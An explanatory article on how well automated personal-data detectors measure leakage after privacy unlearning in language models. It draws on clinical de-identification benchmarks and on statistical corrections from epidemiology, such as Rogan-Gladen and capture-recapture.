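# How reliable automated personal-data detectors are as judges of privacy unlearning

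## What privacy unlearning is and how a detector comes to judge it

Privacy unlearning changes a trained language model so that it no longer gives out personal data it memorised. Language models learn by predicting text in large collections, and they sometimes reproduce passages word for word, including names and phone numbers. Data protection laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let people demand that their data be erased, but deleting the data from a collection does not change a model already trained on it. Unlearning methods alter the model and take far less computation than training a new one. To check the result, researchers often run a detector, an automatic tool that flags personal data in text, on the model's output and count what it flags.

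Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further, on its discharge notes. Some patients then ask the hospital to erase their data. Engineers apply an unlearning method, sample ten thousand texts from the new model, run a detector over them and report that it found no names. How much can the hospital conclude from that result?

A detector's report that it found no names is limited evidence of unlearning, because it can have several causes. The model may really have lost the patients' data. It may still hold the data but reveal it only in response to a cleverer prompt. The detector may have missed names that are in the output. Or the model may be broken. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) applied four unlearning methods to a model trained on 8,820 patient notes. One method scored above 0.9 out of 1 for forgetting randomly chosen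 patients but close to zero for remembering everyone else, because the model had begun repeating the same tokens (word pieces), and a detector would find no names in that output either.

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, a Yale study by Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), comes closest to the hospital's situation, though it involved no unlearning. The team fine-tuned a model on 10,000 inpatient records, ran a detector over 10,000 of its outputs and checked every flagged item by hand against the patient's own notes. They confirmed 3,192 leaked items: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Checking flagged items removes false alarms but does not find what the detector missed, so the team also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the source notes. These contained 30 identifiers that the detector had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as stigmatising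 diagnoses and family relationships. None of the 30 was a name, and 23 were the patient's gender, which is not on the US list of health identifiers, so how bad the detector looks depends a good deal on what counts as personal data.

### Personal data, forget sets and the reference model

Personal data, or personally identifiable information (PII), is information that identifies a person. A direct identifier, such as a name or home address, does this alone, while indirect identifiers do it in combination. An occupation and a town, for example, may each fit thousands of people but together fit only one. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council-run block with a broken lift.

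Laws differ in what they count as personal data. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* explains that the GDPR covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable individual, while the US health privacy rules (HIPAA) use 18 kinds of identifier. Detector studies usually use "protected health information" (PHI) to mean those 18, which include names, phone numbers, record numbers, dates more exact than a year and most places smaller than a state. De-identification means finding such identifiers in a text and removing or replacing them. Ford and colleagues point out that UK and EU law still treats de-identified records as personal data, so de-identification does not make a record anonymous in every legal sense.

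Unlearning begins with a forget set, the part of the training data whose influence the engineers want out of the model. The standard of success is a retrained reference model, trained from the start on everything except the forget set. Jeon, Kwon and Koo (2026), in *UnPII*, write the aim as a formula. If D is all the training data and D_f the forget set, then

Unlearn(model trained on D, D_f) ≈ model trained on D without D_f.

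Retraining is therefore the surest form of unlearning, but it takes a lot of computation. Jeon and colleagues put the original training of Llama 2 7B, a model of modest size, at 184,320 GPU hours, compared with nine to thirteen minutes on one GPU for 20 steps of their own method. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference for the hospital, which would only have to repeat the fine-tuning.

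The reference model can still print plenty of personal data, because it learned from the remaining patients' notes and may leak them. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that when researchers removed the personal data a fine-tuned model had leaked and fine-tuned again without it, the new model leaked other people's data that nobody had been able to extract before. Language models also make up plausible names. So a model may fail a test that demands zero names even though it has forgotten exactly what it should. A model may also pass the test while still holding the whole forget set.

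### How a detector picks what to flag

Here is a short invented note.

> Mrs Lindqvist, the only beekeeper in Holmwick, came in on 3 May. Parkinson's disease, stable. Son's phone: 555-0142.

A careful human reader would mark five continuous stretches of text, called spans, as identifiers: "Lindqvist", "only beekeeper", "Holmwick", "3 May" and "555-0142".

The oldest detectors use hand-written rules, which *De-identification of clinical notes with pseudo-labeling* describes as regular expressions and dictionary look-ups. A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. For example, "three digits, a hyphen, four digits" catches a phone number, and "a capitalised word after Mrs" catches a surname. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules for German hospital letters, looking for digits after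 "Tel." and for names after "Herr", "Frau" or "Dr." A tool like this misses the village name Holmwick unless somebody has added it to the dictionary.

Most de-identification today relies on named entity recognition (NER), according to *Synthetic4Health*. An NER model learns from texts in which people have already marked the names, places and dates. Given a new text, it uses the surrounding words to score each word against each label, then joins neighbouring words with the same label into a span. It can therefore recognise Holmwick as a place from its position in the sentence, even if the name never appeared in the training texts. For the same reason, it can mistake "Parkinson" for a person. The model can return only the labels it learned. In *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, Boutet and Magnana (2025) used a ready-made NER model with four labels (person, place, organisation and miscellaneous),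 none of them specifically for dates or phone numbers. Some tools, such as Philter, a well-known filter for health records, combine the two approaches.

A large language model (LLM) can also serve as a detector, with a written instruction in place of rules or labels. Jeon and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a text and a list of 13 types of personal data, and ask it to return the types present and how many there are. An LLM has enough general knowledge to recognize, in principle, that mentioning a village's only beekeeper identifies her. But the list has no entry for occupation, so whoever writes the instruction decides much of what the detector will flag.

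Suppose a detector flags "Lindqvist", "3 May", "555-0142" and "Parkinson". Recall is the share of real identifiers that it flags, here three of five, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged spans that are real identifiers, here three of four, or 75%. The false alarm wastes a moment of somebody's time, but the two misses are more serious because they leave "the only beekeeper in Holmwick" in the text, which is enough for any neighbour to identify the person.

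These fractions depend on scoring choices. If the detector had flagged only "555" in the number, a strict scorer would record a miss and a lenient one a hit. Ford and colleagues mention another choice, between counting missed identifiers and counting documents with at least one miss. Under the second method, the beekeeper's note counts as a failure even if the detector missed only one of its five spans.

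### Grading with a list and grading without one

If the hospital can write down exactly what it has to erase, it can grade the model without a detector. It searches the output for "Lindqvist" and "555-0142" and counts the hits. This is known-secret matching. Szep and colleagues did it on a real hospital corpus, 26,306 German discharge summaries. They listed the personal data in the notes, gave the model the 50 tokens that came before a patient's or doctor's name, and compared the continuation with the true one. For names they accepted a 90% match, so that a misspelling still counted as a leak, and they stripped phone numbers down to their digits before comparing. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) likewise counts personal data in generated text as leaked only if the same value occurs in the training records. (It reports a "precision" and a "recall" too, but these describe how well an attack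 on the model extracts training data. They should not be read as scores for a detector.)

Matching output against a list of known names can also overcount leaks. Szep and colleagues ran unlearning on 6,000 names and then tested the model on different ones to see whether the effect carried over. The model completed the prompt with the correct name once, but there were 1,587 hits when they counted any name from anywhere in the dataset. The original model, which had never been fine-tuned on the notes, produced 1,940 hits by the same count, so many of these hits must be common names turning up by chance. Even with a list, a grader needs a comparison with a model that never saw the data to tell how many hits are leaks.

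When nobody has the list, the alternative is open-ended detection, in which the detector searches for anything that looks like personal data. The list may be missing because the notes are free text that no one has marked up, or because the auditor comes from outside and has no right to see them. The detector recognises types of string, so it gives the same answer whether "Lindqvist" in the output is a patient, a surgeon or nobody at all. The Yale team could check the records to find out which, but an outside auditor cannot.

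The evaluation in *UnPII* is a fair example of current practice, and it mostly checks the model's output against a list of known items. *UnPII* used GPT-4o to write 1,700 question-and-answer pairs about invented people, covering ten single kinds of personal data and seven combinations. It trained Llama 2 7B on these pairs, then tried to make the model forget 17, 85 or 170 of them. For data with a fixed format, such as phone and social security numbers, a regular expression finds candidates in the output, and the grader records a failure if the correct value is among them. For data without a fixed format, such as names, addresses and hospital records, GPT-4o mini receives the output and the item to forget. It answers yes if the text contains the item literally or gives enough clues to deduce it fully, and no otherwise. One example in the prompt pairs "Los Angeles" with a sentence about the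 city known for the Hollywood sign. The evaluation also uses a similarity score from 0 to 1, but only to measure utility, meaning how well the model still answers questions it should answer.

This is known-secret matching with an LLM in place of the string comparison. The LLM can catch a paraphrase, but its mistakes can make the grade wrong. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a commercial model may make their results vary.

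Many unlearning benchmarks check for known secrets and do not use NER. TOFU, which Davoudi and colleagues call the standard benchmark for language models, consists of questions about fictitious authors, so its makers know every right answer in advance. Davoudi and colleagues' own benchmark combines the two approaches. A biomedical language tool, scispaCy, extracts medical terms from each patient's note, and the grader then checks whether those exact terms appear in the model's answers, so it misses reworded diagnoses. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that evaluation metrics differ substantially between benchmarks. Doubts about NER therefore do not undermine unlearning research as a whole, but they do apply to open-ended audits like the hospital's and to any project that used a detector to compile its list of secrets.

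### The jobs a detector can do in one project

The first of four jobs is to write the list, or choose the forget set, and with thousands of pages of free text a detector often does this. In one of their two experiments, Boutet and Magnana ran NER over a collection of books on which BERT, an older language model, had been trained, and treated all the words it labelled as confidential. These were 380 different words, which occurred about two million times. In their test, the model predicted these words 470,000 times before unlearning and 60,000 times after one pass of unlearning. This large drop covers only the words on the list, so a name that the NER model missed was neither targeted for unlearning nor included in the count.

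Szep and colleagues guarded against this by combining rules, repeated passes with an LLM and a manual review. It took human reviewers to establish that the items still missing were almost all variants of ones already on the list, which is reassuring.

A detector can also supply the training signal. In *UnPII*, GPT-4o mini flags personal data in the model's output, and the flagged data determines a risk index R between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the training loss (the quantity that determines how far the model changes) by 1 + R. Gender alone has an R of 0.173, while a name with a bank account number has an R of 0.665 and so changes the model more. An identifier that GPT-4o mini misses does not increase the loss. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) trains the model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty that grows exponentially with the number of forbidden items counted in its output, so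 any item missed in the count goes unpenalized.

The third job is picking a checkpoint. Engineers save a model at intervals during training and keep one version. In the Yale study, Li and colleagues found that the rate at which one model repeated 30 consecutive tokens of its training text rose from 7.53% after the seventh pass over the data to 11.61% after the tenth. They chose which version to keep by its prediction error on separate records. A privacy team could instead keep the version with the lowest detector count.

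Grading is the last job, and the grade can mislead if the same detector has already done one of the others. A shared detector both steers the unlearning and grades the result, so a low count from it may partly reflect training around its blind spots. A held-out detector has played no part in training or in the choice of checkpoint. *UnPII* falls somewhere between the two. It uses GPT-4o mini for both jobs, but for grading it gives the model a different instruction and shows it the secret.

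### Why hospital notes are the best test record, and where they fall short

Whichever of these jobs a detector does, the result depends on how many real identifiers it catches. Researchers have measured this for longest on clinical notes, from which hospitals are legally required to remove identifiers before sharing them for research. Human readers mark every identifier in a set of notes, and the detector runs over the same notes without having seen them in development. Comparing the two sets of marks gives recall and precision. Ford and colleagues review such tests from 2004 onwards, covering rules, NER and LLMs in languages from Swedish to Chinese, with the best systems above 0.97 on both measures. The review includes no comparable body of tests for model-generated text. One weakness of the clinical evidence is that many of the English-language systems were developed on a single public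 collection of notes, since few outsiders may see identifiable ones.

The larger difficulty is that a clinician's discharge note about a real patient is a different kind of text from a model's imitation of one. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 identifiable notes from family practices and prompted it with what a billing clerk might know: a patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice. In 95.9% of cases, the generated note contained verbatim training text, drawn from an average of 2.81 of the patient's notes. Yet 36% of the matching tokens were in template phrases such as "negative for chest pain", which reveal little about anyone. A detector's recall on whole, coherent notes may differ from its recall on text combined in this way.

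The same experiment shows a leak that a name detector cannot catch, because the attacker types in the name and the model only has to supply the diagnosis. An evaluator could truthfully report that the detector found no names in the output. With those prompts, Ronaghi and colleagues could distinguish patients who had had an abortion from patients who had not with an AUROC of 0.91. This means that when one patient was picked at random from each group, the patient who had had an abortion ranked higher 91% of the time (50% would be chance). For HIV, the AUROC was 0.82.

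## What a detector's leak count says about the true number of leaks

A name detector cannot catch some leaks, such as a diagnosis given in reply to a prompt that already contains the patient's name. For the leaks it could flag, a simple formula relates the number of flags to the number of leaks. Epidemiologists derived this formula for medical tests, which also miss real cases and raise false alarms.

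### From leaks to flags and back

Take the hospital's 10,000 sampled outputs, and suppose that each one either contains a leak or does not. The number that the detector flags depends on three quantities. The true leak rate L is the share of outputs that contain a leak. Recall, r, is here the share of leaking outputs that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate f is the share of leak-free outputs that it flags anyway. On average, the flagged rate p is then

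p = r × L + f × (1 − L).

Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs leak, and the detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. It catches 450 leaks and also flags 95 of the 9,500 clean outputs, so its precision is 450 out of 545, or 83%. If only 100 outputs leaked, the same detector would flag 90 of them and 99 clean outputs, and its precision would drop to 48%. Precision therefore depends on how common leaks are, which is why the formula uses the false-alarm rate instead.

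An auditor sees p and wants L. Writing the formula as p = f + L × (r − f) and solving for L gives

L = (p − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening test results. For the hospital, it gives a leak rate of (0.0545 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.05, which matches the true count of 500 leaks. The correction fails when r equals f, because the detector is then as likely to flag a clean output as a leaking one.

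When leaks are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the hospital's rate were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the same 545 flags would mean about 392 leaks. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate of the infection rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be near zero. Most of the uncertainty arises because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

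All the quantities have to refer to the same unit. Published tests of detectors usually report recall per span, but the hospital is counting outputs. A detector has three chances to flag an output with three leaked names, so recall per output can be much higher than recall per span.

### When unlearning changes the recall

After the hospital applies its unlearning method, 300 outputs leak, but in forms that the detector catches only half the time, such as initials, misspelt surnames or "the only beekeeper in Holmwick". The false-alarm rate stays at 0.01.

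| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True leaks | 500 | 300 | −40% |
| Recall | 0.9 | 0.5 | |
| Leaks flagged | 450 | 150 | |
| False alarms | 95 | 97 | |
| Total flagged | 545 | 247 | −55% |
| Estimate corrected with a recall of 0.9 | 500 | 165 | −67% |

The count falls by 55%, although leakage falls by only 40%. Correcting the count with the old recall gives (0.0247 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about 165 leaks, which is further from the true 300 than the raw count of 247. If the method had removed no leaks and only changed the form of all 500, the detector would have flagged 345 outputs, and the hospital could have reported a 37% improvement.

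Compare this with a mediocre detector whose recall is 0.5 both before and after. It flags 345 outputs and then 247. The raw fall of 28% is too small, because the false alarms do not go away, but the correction recovers 500 and 300 exactly. So a before-and-after comparison needs recall to be stable, and high recall on the original model's output does not guarantee that. In general, the corrected estimates give

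estimated L after / estimated L before = (true L after / true L before) × (r after − f) / (r before − f).

The last factor is 1 only if recall has not changed. In the example it is 0.49 / 0.89, or 0.55, so the estimated share of leakage remaining is 33%, when the true share is 60%.

There is reason to expect a detector's recall to fall after unlearning. Unlearning usually targets a list of exact strings or whatever a detector has flagged, so the leaks that survive are more likely to be variants that the list or detector missed.

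*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to LLMs that grade other models' answers as right or wrong. The grader's error rates are first measured on a calibration set, a sample that humans have also graded. The correction assumes that the probability of each verdict given the truth is the same in the calibration set and the test, though the share of right answers may differ. Several rival methods also need the true share to stay the same. Unlearning is supposed to change that share, so Rogan-Gladen is a better choice than those methods if the calibration data come from the original model. But it does not allow for leaks that have become harder to recognise.

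*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real models that the correction can make the error larger. Two LLM graders marked biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the raw grades put it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. The correction, using one set of error rates for both models, put it 33.0 and 21.8 points lower, and its confidence intervals excluded the true difference. Both graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma. For one grader, the quantity corresponding to r − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

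An audit that measures a detector's recall once and uses it for both the original model and its unlearned version assumes that recall is the same for both. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoids this assumption, but it takes a lot of labelled data when the grader is poor. When Fiedler did this for the biology answers, one of the intervals ran from −64 to +53 points. A different method, which also used labelled answers from each model, got the direction of the difference right but estimated it at 13 to 15 points, about three times its true size.

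The correction doesn't help when the detector flags nothing, as the hospital reported at the start. With p = 0, the numerator is −f, so the estimate is zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case in which an LLM judge checking transaction agents' work flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

### When a flagged span is not a leak

So far the false-alarm rate has been 1%, which is plausible if a false alarm means a mistake such as taking "Parkinson" for a person. In an audit of leaks, though, a correctly labelled name is also a false alarm if it didn't come from the hospital's notes. A fine-tuned model may write a discharge note about a Mrs Almqvist who never existed, or mention a prime minister or an author whose name it learned before fine-tuning. A de-identification test would count the detector's labels for all these names as successes.

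This can make a count nearly useless. Suppose 60% of the leak-free outputs contain an invented name and the detector flags 90% of those. The false-alarm rate is then 0.54, and the detector flags about 5,580 of the original hospital model's outputs, though only 500 contain leaks. Removing every leak would lower the count by only 3%, to 5,400.

Even plain false alarms can outnumber the real personal data a detector finds. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) wrote rule-based detectors for emails, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). They ran the detectors over the Pile, a public training collection of 383 billion tokens, and checked a sample of detections by hand to estimate precision. Of the 1,275,862 phone-number detections, an estimated 278,332 (22%) were real phone numbers. The share was 17% for numbers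 with the +1 country code, 57% for IP addresses and 77% for emails. One typical false alarm was 2147483647, the largest value that a common type of computer integer can hold, which begins with a Dallas area code.

The figure of 278,332 is not an estimate of how many phone numbers the Pile contains. The audit measured precision only, since finding the misses would have meant reading the documents themselves. The full relation is

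real items = items flagged × precision / recall,

so if recall were 0.5, the Pile would contain about 557,000 real numbers. Nor does a real number in the training data have to come out of the model. Subramani and colleagues took 483 confirmed items and gave a model trained on the Pile, Pythia-6.9b, the text that came before each one. It reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, but only 3 to 5% of the phone numbers.

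When a detector flags personal data in text that a model generated, only some of the flagged items may have been in the private training data. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on court cases, company emails and reviews of health facilities. They sampled about four million tokens from each version and tagged the personal data with NER. To filter out what the model already knew, they excluded every item that also appeared in a larger sample from the public GPT-2. Between 14% and 35% of the remaining items were in the training data. The share also depended on how much text they sampled. For the court cases, it fell from 50% after 500,000 tokens to 30% after four million.

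Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that excluding what the base model could already produce also removes some real leaks from the count, such as the name of a private citizen who shares it with a film star, or a secret about a public figure.

Their results also show that a flag count can rise while real leaks fall. They trained some models with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can influence the model. For the largest model they compared on the court cases, this cut the share of the training set's personal data that came out from 23.0% to 3.0%, and the share of output items that were real from 29.6% to 2.9%. Dividing the first share by the second gives the number of distinct items in the output relative to the number in the training data, which is about 0.78 without the protection and 1.02 with it. Real leaks fell by 87%, but the number of distinct items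 in the output rose by nearly a third because the protected model mostly produced made-up people. An auditor who only counted flags would have concluded that the protection had made leakage worse.

Even a match with the training data does not prove that the model memorized it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three multilingual models whose training text is public. When the models were asked to list email addresses or phone numbers, fewer than 1% of those they produced were in the training data. When the prompt gave a person's name and asked for the email address, about 80% of the correct answers were on common public domains such as Gmail, and most followed a pattern like first name, dot, last name. The models could also guess such addresses for people who were not in the training data. Many of the correct phone numbers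 followed prompts that already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number. These models were not fine-tuned on private records, so the low rates do not carry over to the hospital; Li and colleagues confirmed thousands of leaked items in a model fine-tuned on patient notes.

According to *REDACT* (2026), a test set covering 25 languages, no earlier public detector benchmark recorded whether a piece of personal data was actually disclosed, hypothetical, redacted or only partly visible.

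Running a detector on text that cannot contain the thing being counted measures its false alarms directly. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which estimates how much of the web AI has written. They ran their detectors on web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any such text, and treated the flags as evidence about the false-alarm rate. They also let the error rates differ by language, type of site and length of text. For the hospital, notes from the retrained reference model could serve the same purpose. That model writes the same kind of notes and invents the same kind of patients, but it never saw the forget set, so the number of flags on its notes shows how many to expect when nothing from that set is leaking.

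### Estimating what two detectors both miss

The reference model helps with false alarms but not with missed leaks. One way to estimate the number of missed leaks without reading everything is to run a second detector and see how far the two agree. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

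Suppose that people have checked every flag and thrown out the false alarms. Let a be the number of leaks that both detectors flagged, b the number that only the first flagged, c the number that only the second flagged, and x the unknown number that neither flagged. If the detectors miss things independently, the second catches the same share of the leaks that the first caught as of the leaks that the first missed:

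a / (a + b) = c / (c + x).

Multiplying out gives ac + ax = ac + bc, and therefore

x = bc / a.

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses this formula to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records. In the hospital's case, 300 leaks remain after unlearning. If two independent detectors each have a recall of 0.5, they flag 75 of the same leaks, and each flags another 75 alone. The formula correctly estimates that both detectors missed 75 × 75 / 75 = 75 leaks.

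Removing the false alarms first is essential. Two independent detectors with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 would each flag 97 of the 9,700 clean outputs, but both would flag only about one of the same outputs. Almost all the false alarms would therefore be counted in b and c, the outputs flagged by only one detector, and the estimate of missed leaks would rise from 75 to about 385.

The method has other conditions, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out for disease registers. The two sources must cover the same fixed population, and it must be possible to match their entries reliably. For detectors, this means running both on the same outputs and recognising that "Lindqvist" and "Mrs Lindqvist" are one leak. The sources must also be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given source. Detectors are likely to break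 these last two conditions.

Suppose 150 of the 300 leaks are plain full names and the other 150 are disguised. Each detector catches 90% of the plain ones and 10% of the disguised ones, so its overall recall is still 0.5. Within each kind, the two detectors' errors are independent. Both detectors flag 123 leaks, each flags another 27 alone, and neither flags the remaining 123. The formula estimates 27 × 27 / 123, or about 6, missed leaks instead of 123, which gives a total of 183 instead of 300. Under the formula, close agreement implies high recall, but here the detectors agree because the same leaks are easy for both to catch.

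Real detectors do make some of the same errors. Visokay and colleagues tested an open and a commercial version of Pangram, an AI-text detector, and found their errors so strongly correlated that they did not count the commercial version as an independent measurement. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges made such similar errors that the panel provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

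For personal data, the nearest evidence comes from *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026), which combined 13 detectors and counted a token as found if any of them flagged it. If errors were independent, 13 detectors with a recall of only 0.5 would together miss about one token in 8,000. The combination missed just 0.02% of the tokens in people's names in German medical letters, where the researchers had inserted the names themselves. But it missed 6.5% on a collection of news and other texts in English, Chinese and Arabic. Some of the detectors were built for German or clinical text and may have contributed little there, so shared blind spots may not explain the whole shortfall. Still, the combination missed 0.9% on the English part alone. It also wrongly flagged 13% of the non-identifying tokens in the medical letters.

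Positive dependence, where a case in one source is more likely to be in the other, always lowers the estimate of missed cases, and it can't be detected from two sources alone. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes the view that nobody can test the independence assumption directly. A third source makes it possible to check for some kinds of dependence, which is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three. But a third detector trained on the same notes as the first two would add little, because all three could miss the same disguised leaks. The Bohol study merged two closely linked official registers into one source, and an auditor could do the same with detectors from one family.

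A better second source is a random sample that people read in full. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) points out that random sampling makes the two sources independent by design, because whether a case enters the sample doesn't depend on whether the first source found it. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 outputs after unlearning and find 30 leaks, of which the detector had flagged 15. Its recall on the new model's output is therefore about 0.5, and its 150 confirmed leaks imply a total of about 300. This estimate is rough because the sample contains so few leaks. By chance, the detector could easily have flagged 10 or 20 of the 30, which would have put the total at 450 or 225. The reviewers also need the patients' records, because without them they would miss many of the same initials and descriptions as the detector,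 and the estimate would again be too low.

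## Tests on annotated hospital notes from the detector's own setting

To estimate leaks from a flag count, an auditor needs to know the detector's recall. Most published recall figures come from hand-annotated hospital notes, which usually resemble those the developers worked with. The notes may come from the same hospital, and the annotators may have followed the same instructions. These similarities favour the detector, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to what an auditor should expect on a model's output.

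### The i2b2 shared tasks

In 2006 Özlem Uzuner, Yuan Luo and Peter Szolovits organised a de-identification competition for i2b2, a US research project on clinical data. The teams used 889 discharge summaries with about 19,500 marked identifiers. The organisers had replaced the real identifiers with invented ones so that they could share the text. Teams developed their systems on 669 summaries and were scored on the other 220. According to *Evaluating the state of the art in automatic de-identification* (2007), seven teams submitted sixteen runs, and the best scored above 98% on the F-measure, an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two. The systems recognised most identifiers that appeared in no dictionary but had trouble with ambiguous ones, such as a surname that is also the name of a disease.

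A second competition, in 2014, used a finer set of labels. Its 1,304 records contain 28,867 identifiers of 23 types, including professions and hospitals, according to *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*. Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020) report in *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)* that the winning system, from Nottingham, had a recall of 96.3% on the identifiers HIPAA covers, and that a neural network published in 2017 reached 97.4%.

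*An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification* notes that a third collection, from 2016, is no longer in circulation because of privacy concerns. A system that scores well on a shared collection may not do well even on other notes from the same hospital. Norgeot and colleagues mention that the best system in the 2006 competition later failed seriously on notes from the hospital that had supplied the competition's collection, because those notes were not part of it.

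### Three systems and the price of high recall

Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, built a rule-based system to remove identifiers from the notes in MIMIC II, a US intensive-care database. The system found 96.7% of the 1,779 identifiers in the 2,434 nursing notes used to develop it. The team then tested it on 1,836 other nursing notes from the same database. Fourteen reviewers each read about 130 of these notes after an early version of the software had cleaned them, and looked for remaining identifiers. The team promised money to whoever found the most, but nobody marked all the identifiers in this second set. The results section lists 78 misses, while the abstract gives 90, and none of the missed names was a patient's.

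The team needed the total number of identifiers in the test notes to calculate recall, and estimated it from the first set. That set had 474 identifiers per 100,000 words before the researchers added extra ones to make the test harder. At the same density, the 296,400 words of test notes would contain about 1,405 identifiers, and the 78 misses would give a recall of 1 − 78 / 1,405, or 0.94. If the test notes had only 300 identifiers per 100,000 words, recall would be 0.91.

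Much of the system's success on the development notes came from lists of the patients, the clinicians, and the nearby towns and hospitals. Without these lists, overall recall fell from 0.967 to 0.834, and recall for locations fell from 0.97 to 0.37. A hospital auditing its own model could supply such lists, but an outside auditor usually could not.

McMurry, Fitch and colleagues (2013), in *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling*, trained a model to recognise ordinary medical language rather than identifying words. A word that appears often in journal articles and medical dictionaries is unlikely to identify a patient, while a rare noun or number might. On the 220 test summaries from 2006, the system found 98% of the identifying words with a precision of 62%. Against the original seven teams, it would have come first for recall and last for precision.

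Philter takes the same idea further by removing every word that none of its steps has marked as safe, including words it cannot classify. Norgeot and colleagues developed it on 2,500 notes from the University of California, San Francisco, and tested it on another 2,000 from there. Recall was 99.46% and precision 78%. On the 514 test records from the 2014 competition, recall was 99.92%, so it did not fall on notes from outside the university. But that figure is not strictly comparable with the winner's 96.3%, because the team first relabelled several kinds of word as safe to match HIPAA, including country names and years standing alone.

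False alarms matter much more in an audit of rare leaks than in removing identifiers from hospital records, where deleting some harmless words does little damage. The 2006 summaries contain 39 identifying words on average, so a detector with 98% recall and 62% precision also flags about 23 harmless words in each. If a hospital ran such a detector over 10,000 generated notes, it would flag at least one word in nearly all of them, whether or not anything had leaked. With a false-alarm rate per note close to 1, no correction could recover the number of leaks from the count of flagged notes. An auditor who picks the detector with the highest published recall may well pick one like this.

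### How the scoring rule changes the result

The same output can receive very different scores. *Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran's health administration clinical documents* (Ferrández, South and colleagues, 2012) compared five systems on 225 notes containing 5,416 marked identifiers. Two people marked each note independently, a third settled their disagreements, and a fourth examined the difficult cases.

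Three of the systems, HMS Scrubber, MeDS and MIT deid (the 2008 system), use rules. The other two, MIST and HIDE, learn from marked-up text. The team first trained them on the i2b2 summaries from 2006 and then retrained them on the veterans' notes, so only the retrained versions were working in their own setting. For the retraining, the team split the 225 notes into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine.

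An exact match requires the detector's span to start and end where the human readers' span does. A fully contained match requires the detector to cover the whole identifier but allows extra characters around it. A partial match requires an overlap of only one character. Ferrández and colleagues also scored each system twice, once with all identifiers pooled and once requiring the detector to label the type correctly. The table gives recall.

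| System | Exact, pooled | Fully contained, pooled | Partial, pooled | Partial, right type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Scrubber | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| MeDS | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| MIT deid | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| MIST, trained on i2b2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| HIDE, trained on i2b2 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| MIST, retrained | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| HIDE, retrained | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

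MIT deid's recall is either zero or 0.64, depending on how matches are scored. The rule-based systems often include a title or punctuation mark that the human annotators left out, such as the "Dr." in "Dr. Sands", so exact matching counts the name as missed even though the system found it. Extra characters do not explain the low scores under the rule that the detected text must contain the whole name, because that rule allows them. MeDS found at least part of 99% of the patients' names but covered only 69% of them completely.

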